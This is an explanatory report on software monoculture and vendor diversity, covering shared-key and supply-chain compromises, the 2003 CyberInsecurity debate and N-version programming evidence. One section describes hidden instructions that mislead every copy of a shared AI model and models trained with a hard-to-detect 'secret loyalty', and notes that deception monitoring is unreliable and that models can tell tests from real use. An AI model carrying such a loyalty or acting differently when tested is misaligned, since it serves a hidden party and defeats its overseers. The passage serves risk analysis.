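# Software monoculture, vendor diversity and the compromise of many institutions at once

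## What a software monoculture is and how one compromise reaches many institutions

A software monoculture is a population of institutions or machines that mostly run the same software, service or AI model. Suppose a country's foreign, trade and finance ministries all sign in through one identity service, which checks who a user is and issues a digital pass, or token, that the mail server accepts. The service signs each token with a secret key. An attacker who obtains that key can sign tokens in any official's name and read all three ministries' mail without breaking into any ministry computer. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents, describes a similar attack. In 2023, a hacking group used one stolen Microsoft key to open mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State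 and Commerce departments.

If one of the three ministries had bought its sign-in service from another vendor, the key would not have worked against it. This is the basic argument for vendor diversity, but it is harder to say how much protection diversity gives in practice and what drawbacks it has.

The term "monoculture" comes from farming. Irish farmers in the 1840s planted genetically identical potatoes, and one blight spread through the whole crop. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier (2010) argues that networked computers face a similar risk, because when everybody runs the same operating system, application or networking protocol, a single exploit (a working method of abusing a flaw) can affect everybody. Unlike blight, attackers choose their targets, and a component that gives access to hundreds of institutions is worth far more effort to them than one that gives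 access to three. The Cyber Safety Review Board regards cloud services as high-value targets because so many organisations depend on them.

Monocultures persist because using the same software as everyone else has benefits. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* notes that firms adopt widely used software for its economies of scale, and Marketplace's *When businesses run standardized software, small problems can quickly grow* (2024) quotes the view that a small, standardised set of programs also has security benefits. As a result, one vendor can come to hold most of a market. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* cites a study by the consulting firm Omdia, which found that Microsoft held about 85 per cent of the US government's market for office software at the time.

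Some writers apply the word "monoculture" to a single organisation that relies on one vendor, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Risks associated with IT monoculture needs further examination* does. But the risk of many institutions being compromised at once depends on the software they share across the whole population. Ten ministries do not form a monoculture if each buys everything from one vendor but no two use the same vendor. They do if they all run the same mixture of five products, and a flaw in any of the five then reaches all of them.

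### The main terms

A vendor is a company that supplies software or a hosted service, which is software that runs on the vendor's machines and that customers use over the internet. A vendor that supplies an AI model is a model provider. Customers often stay with a vendor they would otherwise leave, because they would have to move their documents and all the programs connected to the old system, and their staff would have to learn new habits. This difficulty of switching is called lock-in. Interoperability, the ability of systems from different vendors to exchange data and work together, reduces it. For example, a ministry can change its mail vendor fairly easily if messages still arrive and old archives still open. Interoperability is also necessary for ministries to use different vendors, because they still have to work with one another.

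NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide from the US standards institute, describes redundancy as providing several protected instances of a critical resource, and diversity as using heterogeneity to reduce common-mode failures, in which several systems fail from one cause. Three identical mail servers are redundant but not diverse. They protect a ministry against a broken disk, because disks seldom break on the same day, but a flaw in the mail program is present in all three. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) based their case against the dominance of Windows on this difference.

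Diversity alone does not keep an attacked institution working. If one ministry uses vendor A and another uses vendor B, an attack on A's product spares the second ministry but leaves the first without a backup. To keep working, the first would need B's product in reserve, which combines diversity with redundancy. Even a column in Communications of the ACM that is otherwise sceptical about moving away from Windows calls this combination a well-established route to reliability.

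Independence is a stricter condition than either. Two systems are independent when the compromise of one doesn't change the probability that the other is compromised. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of being compromised in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that both are compromised in the same year is one in a hundred. If every attack that works on one also works on the other, that chance is one in ten, and the second system adds no protection against a joint loss. For two different products, the chance is normally somewhere between these figures, because the same administrators may configure both badly or one determined attacker may target both.

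When a shared component does hand an attacker several institutions through one flaw, stolen key or corrupted update, the event is a common-mode compromise.

Rulers who fear their own officers face a political version of this problem. Coup-proofing refers to the measures they take to make a seizure of power from within the state less likely to succeed. One such measure, counterbalancing, divides armed power among separate forces that can oppose one another, so a plotter who wins over the army must still contend with another force, such as a presidential guard.

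### Compromise, outage and withdrawal

Three kinds of event can affect all of a vendor's customers at once, and public discussion tends to treat them as the same thing. In a compromise, an attacker gains control of systems or data. In an outage, the service stops. In a withdrawal, the supplier or a government cuts off access to a service that still works.

CrowdStrike's security software failed in July 2024, causing an outage. Marketplace reported that airlines cancelled or delayed thousands of flights and that some hospitals reportedly went back to pen and paper, but no attacker was inside their systems. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both for everyone, including users in the United States, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US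 blocks access to foreigners* (2026). Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* reports that its other models kept running. European officials drew a lesson about technological sovereignty, and Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* describes a question in the House of Lords about British dependence on American companies in health, education and security.

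Outages and supplier withdrawals call for different remedies. A spare system of almost any make will carry an institution through an outage, as long as the spare doesn't depend on the part that stopped. Protection against a withdrawal depends on who can give the supplier orders. Two American model providers offer little protection if one US government order can bind both, however different their models are.

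A compromise is harder to deal with than an outage because the service keeps working. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group behind the 2023 intrusion could read some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks. Switching to another vendor afterwards would not have undone the copying of emails. Vendor diversity limits how many institutions one attack can reach, but only if it is in place beforehand.

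Precautions against one kind of event can make another more likely. Microsoft stopped manually replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to that procedure. The key that attackers used in 2023 dated from 2016. From here on, this report deals mainly with compromise, and covers outages and withdrawals where they affect the same choice of vendor.

### The routes from one component to many institutions

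The simplest way for one compromise to reach many institutions is through a flaw in software they share. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so an attacker who has worked out how to exploit one copy can reuse most of that work against the others. When each institution installs the software itself, the attacker still has to reach every victim separately, and institutions that have already installed the vendor's correction are safe from that flaw. When the vendor hosts the software, one flaw on its side may expose every customer at once, and one correction may close it for all of them. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* describes an example in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, that could have given an attacker full access to virtually every customer. Microsoft patched it, and no one is known to have exploited it.

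With a corrupted update, the vendor's own delivery system carries the attack. Computers are set up to trust a vendor's updates, and they check a digital signature to make sure that nobody has altered the file on its way. The check can't detect changes that an attacker inside the vendor made before the program was signed. Institutions that update promptly, which is otherwise good practice, then receive the attacker's code first. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 took this route, as Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* recalls. Installing such an update gives the attacker an opening, which they may use at some institutions and ignore at others, so there can be far more installations than break-ins. CSF Tools' *SC-29* reproduces a NIST security control that recommends a diverse set of technologies, partly because supply chain attacks are among the causes of common-mode failure. The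 same page shows that none of NIST's standard baselines includes the control, not even the one for high-impact systems.

An attacker who steals a signing key or takes over an administrator account at the vendor can reach customers who have made no mistake. The mail server in the opening example checks whether a token has a valid signature, and a forged token signed with the real key has one. The extent of the damage depends on what the vendor lets that key sign. Some of a vendor's staff can also enter or change many customers' systems, and whoever takes over one of their accounts can do the same. Victims are badly placed to notice these attacks because the vendor holds much of the evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that in 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of the organisations affected.

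A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. It needs no access to the vendor's systems and, once released, no further action from its author. This kind of spread from system to system is called a cascade. Monoculture makes each step easier because the next machine probably has the same flaw as the last. An institution that runs different software protects others as well as itself, because a worm that cannot run on its machines cannot use them to reach other institutions.

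AI models are software too, and all of these routes apply to the programs and servers around them. The models themselves add two more. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. The input might be a user's question, or an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document the model reads for an institution. If forty agencies use one model to sort their correspondence, an attacker can send the same misleading letter to all forty.

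The outcome would vary somewhat, because each agency gives the model its own instructions and filters, and a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that a fault in one of them can spread to everything that depends on it.

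The other route specific to AI starts in training. An intruder, an employee or the model provider itself could train a model to behave normally except under conditions that only they know. A hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group is called a secret loyalty. Every institution that uses the model would receive the secret loyalty with the weights, and unlike an accidental flaw, it would have a beneficiary from the start.

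A hidden loyalty in a model could be very difficult to detect. A reviewer can read a conventional program line by line, if the vendor allows it, but a model's weights are numbers with no readable instructions in them. Bengio and colleagues judge that current methods of monitoring a model's internal computation for signs of deception are not robust or reliable, and they note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This evidence is indirect, because neither finding is about deliberately planted behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary testing to catch a well-hidden loyalty.

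### The layers at which sharing occurs

All these routes depend on something the institutions share, and brand names are a poor guide to what that is. Two products with different names can have something in common at any of several layers.

| Layer | What two brands may have in common | What an attacker might reach through it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | One company makes both and guards the keys to both | Customers of either brand |
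| Product | Both are built on the same underlying program or AI model | Users of every service built on it |
| Code library | Both contain the same ready-made code | Every product that includes the faulty code |
| Cloud host | Both run in one company's data centres | Systems and data of both services |
| Protocol | Both follow the same rules for exchanging data | Any product that follows them, if the fault is in the rules |

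The 2023 intrusion shows how sharing at one layer can undo separation at another. Microsoft kept the signing keys for consumer and business accounts in separate systems, so a consumer key should never have opened a government mailbox. But it also set up a common service that listed the valid keys of both kinds. The software development kits (packages of ready-made code) that programmers at Microsoft and its partners used did not properly distinguish between the two kinds, and some applications, including mail, accepted either.

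An institution can also belong to monocultures at more than one layer of its software. In an article about the CrowdStrike outage, Prospect reported that Windows ran on roughly 73 per cent of the world's desktop computers and that almost 60 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used CrowdStrike's product. Many firms therefore belonged to two monocultures, and replacing either product would have removed them from only one.

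A buyer who adds a second brand may gain only one kind of diversity. NIST lists design diversity and supply chain diversity as separate approaches, and two differently designed products that draw on the same supplier can provide the first without the second. Two products can also share a weakness without sharing a part. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* starts from the observation that different software products can share vulnerabilities, and Bengio and colleagues raise the same possibility for AI models that different companies trained separately.

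Customers, including ministries, can seldom check what two brands have in common. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud companies do not always disclose a flaw in their own infrastructure when customers don't have to do anything to fix it, which makes it hard for customers to understand the risks they are taking.

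## The 2003 argument against monoculture and its critics

The best-known case against software monoculture is *CyberInsecurity*, which seven security specialists published on 24 September 2003. Worms had been spreading across the internet that summer, and one of them, Blaster, exploited a flaw in Windows to infect more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month, according to Stamp's *Risks of Monoculture* (2004). The lead author of *CyberInsecurity*, Dan Geer, was chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake, and his co-authors included Bruce Schneier. They wrote about Microsoft but said their reasoning would apply to any company with similar dominance.

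The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had an interest in the matter. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) described the trade group as closely associated with most of Microsoft's major competitors. In its introduction to the report, the association accused Microsoft of making its software complex to shut out rivals illegally, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Others made similar points without the association's help. RedMonk notes that the research firm Gartner published much the same advice a few weeks later, and ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a 2002 letter in which biologists compared the spread of computer viruses with contagion.

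Geer lost his job at @stake, which had Microsoft as a customer. The company announced his departure the day after the report came out. According to Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, it gave his last day as the Tuesday before publication, although Geer had introduced himself to reporters as an employee on the Wednesday. Both companies denied that Microsoft had any part in the decision. Geer doubted this but said nobody would ever be able to establish the truth. He also said he had asked nine people while looking for an academic co-author, and all of them had called the subject too hot for someone in their position.

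### The argument in six premises

Geer and colleagues don't number their premises, but their argument has six:

1. Nearly all computers share the same flaws. The authors cite one estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of US sales of consumer client software in 2002, and another that put its market share above 97 per cent.
2. Attacks therefore cascade. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because they had to guess very little about the next machine.
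3. Redundancy protects against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach every copy.
4. Only diversification limits the damage.
5. Lock-in stops buyers from diversifying. Microsoft ties its applications tightly to Windows, and people who want to leave Office still have to exchange documents with everyone who uses it.
6. Governments must therefore act, both as regulators and as buyers.

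The 2003 argument rests mainly on the difference between redundancy and diversification. A backup generator helps because breakdowns happen by chance, but a worm that can take over one computer can take over an identical spare in the same way, so the spare gives no protection against it.

The authors also argued that better maintenance wouldn't be enough. They accepted that experts could guard a few unique systems, such as airport flight control, but most of the growth in computing was among ordinary users with little skill. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days, and few people could keep up. Operators of critical infrastructure often delayed patching because a faulty patch might stop a service that had to keep running. The patch that would have stopped Slammer had been available for six months when the worm struck.

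### Whether the machines are really alike

A 94 per cent market share doesn't mean that 94 per cent of computers are open to the same attack. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, Aucsmith (2003) objected to the phrase "essentially the same software" and to the report's talk of cascading failures. Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, made the point with his Windows computer, which had its own combination of patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus files.

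Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, replied that Ranum had confused a monoculture with a set of clones. Geer argued that machines form a monoculture once the share with a common vulnerability passes a critical threshold, however much they differ in other ways. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the premise hard to test because, as Geer added, people may notice the threshold only after crossing it.

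By 2010, Schneier had accepted much of Ranum's point. He observed that the Storm worm had infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most one in a hundred. He attributed the difference to updated antivirus software, locked-down networks and other local variation.

Variation of this kind protects machines better than it protects institutions. If one computer in a hundred is open to an attack, a ministry with 500 computers will have about five vulnerable ones, and an attacker may need only one to get in. Local variation also matters less when a vendor hosts the software, because every customer then relies on the same running service. In 2023, Microsoft's mail servers accepted forged tokens regardless of which antivirus files a ministry had on its own computers.

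### Whether popularity or poor design is to blame

Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, argued in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that monoculture had nothing to do with the problem, because any popular operating system would attract virus writers. Macintosh users had regularly suffered from viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. Of the previous year's 29 security advisories from the Computer Emergency Response Team, 16 concerned Linux or other open-source products.

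Geer and his co-author Peter Gutmann agreed with part of this. Geer told InternetNews that an all-Linux monoculture would be just as bad, and Gutmann said much the same to the NZ Herald. Replacing one dominant system with another would therefore achieve little. The popularity and monoculture explanations are compatible, though. Freedom to Tinker (2004) pointed out that a large market share both attracts attackers and helps a worm spread. Both effects weaken as the share falls. However, Gartenberg's Macintosh example shows that a product can attract attackers long before it has most of the market.

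Other critics blamed Microsoft's engineering. Udell, in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed with The Register, a technology news site, that a monoculture with a sound basic design need not suffer cascades. The report is partly open to this objection because it discusses the quality of Windows at length. It says that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as their competitors, and should therefore be assumed to have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. The second figure was calculated by roughly squaring the first, on the theory that complexity grows with the square of code size, rather than by counting flaws.

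The argument requires only that any large program contains flaws its maker hasn't found, which is a weaker claim than the estimate. Geer pointed out in 2004 that people found new vulnerabilities in Windows 2000 less than a week after some of its source code leaked. He inferred that national laboratories had probably known of them for a long time. Better engineering gives attackers fewer flaws to find, but in a monoculture each remaining flaw still affects nearly everyone.

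### Whether diversification limits the damage

*Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* (Cowan, 2003), published a month before the report, questioned the comparison with backup equipment. Using different makes of equipment helps against breakdowns because the faults are random and independent, but an intelligent attacker can defeat two different systems with roughly twice the effort of defeating one. Running both systems also costs the defender roughly twice as much. If Cowan's estimate is right, diversity will deter a hobbyist who writes worms far more than it will deter a foreign intelligence service.

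Schneier added in 2010 that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so one that contains several kinds of system is open to attacks on any of them. He also thought one operating system locked down by experts was far safer than two set up by less skilled staff.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, gave these objections their most careful treatment. (Schneider is a different person from Schneier.) In October 2007 they held a workshop for the US Air Force, which had decided to buy only desktop computers with nearly identical software. The workshop report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), sorts attacks by the kind of weakness they exploit.

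| Kind of attack | What the attacker exploits | If all the machines are the same | If the machines differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Safer, because experts can design one setup and lock it | Less safe, because staff must get many setups right |
| Technology | Errors in the design or code of the software | Less safe, because one exploit works on all of them | Safer, because each exploit works on only some |
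| Trust | Machines that accept requests from others in their group | No protection | Less safe, because the attacker can enter through whichever machine is easiest |

The workshop's participants believed that configuration mistakes were the main source of weakness at the time, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead with its standard desktop. They had no data on how common each kind of attack was, and the report suggests that the National Security Agency could check. It also warns that once the Air Force had removed the easy configuration mistakes, attackers would turn to flaws in the software that every machine shared.

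The objection about trust is the strongest one against diversification, but it applies only within the kind of network the report describes, an enclave whose machines trust one another more than they trust outsiders. A second operating system gives an attacker a second way into the enclave, and from there the attacker can reach the other machines. If the trade and finance ministries do not accept each other's credentials, the trade ministry's use of a different vendor gives an attacker no new route into the finance ministry. Schneier's remark about the weakest component has the same limit. Using different products across institutions can prevent one break-in from leading to many, even though mixing products within an institution can make it easier to break into.

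The same distinction applies when an attacker steals a vendor's key and exploits customers' trust in that vendor. A second vendor limits the damage if each institution trusts only one of the two, but an attacker with either key can steal mail from an institution that accepts tokens from both.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which a tool randomly changes each copy of a program without altering what the program does. Stamp had described a version of this in 2004. Even if every copy contains the same error, an attacker will probably need to rework the attack for each one. According to the workshop report, the defence works only with some probability and tends to turn a takeover into a crash, which is little help to an air force that needs its systems to keep running. Automated diversity would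 not have helped in the 2023 intrusion either, because a server accepts a token with a genuine signature however the server's code is arranged.

Another objection concerns the standards that all computers must follow to communicate. Stamp noted that different operating systems give no protection against an attack on a shared protocol, such as one that ties up a server with connection requests that the sender never completes. The workshop report calls standards a form of monoculture. Geer replied that the trouble usually lies in shared code. When attackers exploited a widely used network-management protocol in 2003, he traced the weakness to virtually the whole world's reliance on one program to process the protocol's data format. Sommerfeld (2003), in *Monoculture*, agreed that most exploitable problems come from errors in implementing a protocol, and added that having many protocols would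 leave programmers less time to implement each one well. This supports the 2003 report's call for common standards implemented by several competing products.

The word "only" in the fourth premise is harder to defend. Schneier credited fast patching and updated antivirus software with limiting the spread of worms, and Geer came to favour such measures too. CRN's *Security Guru* reports that his proposed solutions included banning computers from the internet if they lacked the latest antivirus patches.

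### Why buyers choose the same product

Geer and Aucsmith (2003) disagreed in *Monoculture*, a paired exchange, about why organisations all run the same software. Aucsmith argued that it costs less to buy, run and maintain. Many firms have also written their own programs, which they would have to rewrite for each additional system. He compared these firms with airlines, which standardise their fleets to save money even though a design defect could then ground every aircraft they own. He complained that security specialists forget that organisations have computers to get work done.

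Geer didn't dispute the cost. Schneier (2007), in *Dan Geer on Trade-Offs and Monoculture*, quotes him as writing that security is a means and not an end, which is close to Aucsmith's own view. The airline comparison is weaker than it looks because it considers only one buyer. One airline can sensibly fly a single type of aircraft as long as other airlines fly different types. If they all flew the same type, a single defect could stop air travel altogether, and no airline would have considered that risk when it chose its fleet.

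Stamp described the same mismatch in software as a tragedy of the commons. The internet as a whole would gain from more diversity, but each buyer gains from choosing the popular product, for which help is easy to find. This weakens the claim that buyers fail to diversify because of lock-in, since many would choose the same product even if switching were free. It also strengthens the case for government action, because measures against lock-in would not be enough to change what those buyers choose.

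Not everyone who saw the danger wanted governments to intervene. Udell agreed that the monoculture was a security risk but expected competition from open-source software to do more than legislation. Four years after the report urged governments to set an example of diversity, the US Air Force was doing the opposite, and a group of security experts had advised it to continue.

### The proposals and the 50 per cent rule

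Most of the report's remedies targeted Microsoft. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to make the company publish the interface specifications for Windows and Office and support other companies in building replacement parts. They suggested barring it from releasing Office for Windows until it had equivalent versions for Linux and Mac OS X. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would leave customers with two monopolies.

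"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should exceed 50 per cent of the installed base in critical industries or in government. It stated that such a rule "would moot monoculture risk", meaning that the problem would no longer arise. The paper did not show how the figure was derived.

A 50 per cent cap guarantees that at least half of all machines escape a flaw that exists in only one operating system, but a worm could still spread among the others. Geer himself drew a comparison with herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that a disease dies out. Suppose that when every computer runs the same system, each infected machine infects ten others before somebody cleans it. If only half of the computers run that system, half of the attempts fail and each infected machine infects five others, so the worm still spreads. It dies out only when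 each machine infects fewer than one other on average, which in this example requires a market share below 10 per cent. A 50 per cent cap would stop only worms for which each infected machine would infect fewer than two others if every computer ran the same system.

The cap would still slow the worm. At ten new infections per machine, a worm passes a million victims in the sixth round of spreading, and at five it needs nine rounds. The extra time is useful if people are installing a patch in the meantime, but it doesn't remove the risk.

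Past attacks also suggest that a 50 per cent share has no special significance. The Macintosh viruses Gartenberg mentioned spread among users of a product with a much smaller share. In 2004 Geer described the Witty worm, which had nothing to do with Windows and attacked security software that only some users had chosen. It appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw was disclosed and started from more than a hundred places at once.

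The number of institutions an attacker can reach also depends on how the two systems are distributed. If a government has ten ministries of equal size, and five run system A while five run system B, a flaw in A exposes five ministries. If every ministry runs A on half of its computers and B on the other half, a flaw in either system exposes all ten. Both arrangements comply with the rule equally well. The rule also covers only operating systems, so both halves could depend on the same library or sign-in service.

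Schneier, who had endorsed the 50 per cent rule, wrote in 2010 that "two is little better than one" and contrasted two operating systems with the hundreds of varieties of South American potato. That understates the benefit of a second system, since keeping half of a government's computers out of an attacker's hands is a large gain. But the six premises support only a smaller share for the leading product, not the specific figure of 50 per cent. The rule is attractive mainly for practical reasons. An official can check it, and buyers who must run two systems side by side have a reason to demand interoperability, which weakens lock-in.

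### What Geer has argued since

Geer continued to see monoculture as dangerous. *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (Naraine, 2006) reports that, three years after the report, he said the risks had not changed, but he felt "total vindication" because Microsoft was adding a form of automated diversity to its next version of Windows. He returned to monoculture in a later post for Lawfare, which chicksdaddy summarised in *OpenSSL*, this time using the example of OpenSSL, a code library that many products use to encrypt their traffic.

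Geer later moved from operating systems to the internet as a whole. In *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) argue that concentration affects all three components of risk: threat, vulnerability and impact. As users, links and market share gather around a few large hubs, so does the risk, and the total risk to the system grows. They recommend better measurement, more diversity of systems, software and firms, and insurance prices that reflect market concentration. They also advise against connecting critical systems to everything else.

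Hubs of this kind do not fit the two categories of serious danger that Geer and his co-authors described in 2003: attacks on unique systems, which specialists could guard, and cascades through masses of ordinary computers. A sign-in service for hundreds of institutions is a unique system guarded by specialists, yet an attacker who defeats them can reach as many victims as a worm might, without a cascade. Geer and his co-authors believed that advanced societies had largely made the investments needed to protect their unique systems, but the key stolen in the 2023 intrusion was one that Microsoft's own specialists were supposed to be guarding.

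## How much protection a second vendor gives

Adding a second vendor can make a government less likely to have every ministry compromised at once. How much less likely depends mainly on how often an attack that defeats one vendor's product also defeats the other's.

### An example with four institutions

Suppose four institutions each have a 5 per cent chance of being compromised in any year. If they all run one platform, and any attack that compromises one compromises them all, the chance that all four are compromised is also 5 per cent, or one year in 20. If each runs a different platform and the compromises are independent, the chance is 0.05 to the fourth power, which is 0.000625 per cent, or one year in 160,000.

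However, four platforms also give attackers four chances to succeed. Each institution has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding compromise in a given year, so all four avoid it in 81.5 per cent of years (0.95⁴). At least one is compromised in the other 18.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on the shared platform. The expected number of compromised institutions is 0.2 a year in both cases, but with separate platforms they are usually compromised one at a time rather than all four together.

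The same reasoning works for any number of institutions, n, that each fall with probability p:

| | All fall | At least one falls | Expected number that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared platform | p | p | np |
| n independent platforms | pⁿ | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | np |

Diversity therefore makes it less likely that every institution is compromised at once, but more likely that at least one is. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the institutions do. If three working ministries can cover for a fourth, losing all four at once is far more than four times as bad as losing one. But if all four hold copies of the same secret, a spy needs to break into only one, so separate platforms make the secret less safe.

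### The beta factor

Products seldom fail independently, so multiplying their failure probabilities can greatly exaggerate the benefit of diversity. Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and generators. One measure they use is the beta factor, the fraction of a system's failures that come from causes it shares with the other systems.

Suppose that beta is 0.1. One tenth of each institution's 5 per cent risk, or 0.5 percentage points, then comes from events that defeat every platform together, such as an attack on a code library they all contain. The other 4.5 points come from events that affect one platform only. All four institutions fall if the shared event happens or if four separate events happen in the same year:

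P(all fall) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The second term is only about 0.0004 per cent, so the total is about 0.5 per cent. Using four platforms instead of one therefore makes the loss of all four institutions ten times less likely, compared with eight thousand times less likely under independence.

The table adds the case of two platforms, each serving two of the institutions.

| Arrangement | All four fall | At least one falls |
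|---|---|---|
| One shared platform | 5% | 5% |
| Two platforms, independent | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Two platforms, beta 0.1 | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Four platforms, independent | 0.000625% | 18.5% |
| Four platforms, beta 0.1 | 0.5% | 17.2% |

With beta at 0.1, the second platform provides most of the protection. It cuts the chance of losing all four from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and adding two more platforms only brings it down to 0.5 per cent. More vendors would not reduce it further, because the shared event compromises them all. A buyer who wants more protection has to find products with less in common. Four platforms would cut the chance by a factor of 100 if beta were 0.01, but only by a factor of two if it were 0.5.

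The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every platform, when many flaws affect only two products out of four. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a real estimate has to come from evidence about how often different products fail together.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some of the best evidence comes from N-version programming, a technique for making software reliable. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

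In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the answers against those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

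The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs, based on the published test statistic. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so copying between classmates is an unlikely explanation.

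Some of the students made the same mistakes, and about half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

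Even so, extra versions helped. The two researchers' later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions combined by a vote, about 17 times better. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

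The published counts also give a rough estimate of beta. When one program failed, any other given program failed on the same input about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent if failures were independent. A beta of 0.02 would be good news for a ministry choosing a second mail system if inputs arrived at random, as they did in the experiment. But an attacker who found an input that defeats eight programs could use it every time, even if it came up only twice in a million random tests.

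### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a six-page specification and too few acceptance tests, and had not required any particular development method. Avizienis believed that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, he and his colleagues had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

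Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing, and that the students' programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The program in the newer UCLA study was also small by industrial standards, and its specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. They added that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

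The best answer to the critics was that another experiment repeated the result. For *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led team collected 20 programs from four universities, ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team.

The objection about scale is stronger, and Knight and Leveson had accepted from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. Commercial products are thousands of times larger than a student assignment, and their makers use different tools and methods, which could make the products fail together less often. But each student wrote a whole program separately, so the experiment measured only the mistakes people make when working separately. Commercial vendors often build on the same libraries,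 and flaws in that shared code add to those mistakes.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent when they have to be extremely rare. A vendor's claim that its product fails independently of a competitor's therefore deserves some suspicion, however much the vendor has tested it.

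### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never meet can write programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². The average over all inputs is:

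E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so in all other cases two programs fail together more often than that.

The same reasoning applies to attacks on products. Suppose that 90 per cent of attacks defeat no product, while each of the other 10 per cent defeats half of the products on the market. Any one product then falls to 5 per cent of attacks. If products failed independently, both products in a pair would fall to 0.25 per cent of attacks, but the true figure is a quarter of 10 per cent, or 2.5 per cent. Half of the attacks that defeat the first product also defeat the second, even if no vendor has copied another's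 code.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they assumed a distribution in which about 99 per cent of inputs caused no failures. With a majority vote, five versions would fail about a hundred times less often than one. The independence formula gives an improvement of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five under independence. These figures, unlike the formula, depend on the assumed distribution.

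They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures, because the chance of a shared error probably varies with the input. The beta factor has the same weakness, so a buyer who estimates it from ordinary breakdowns may get a figure far too low for the unusual inputs that attackers look for.

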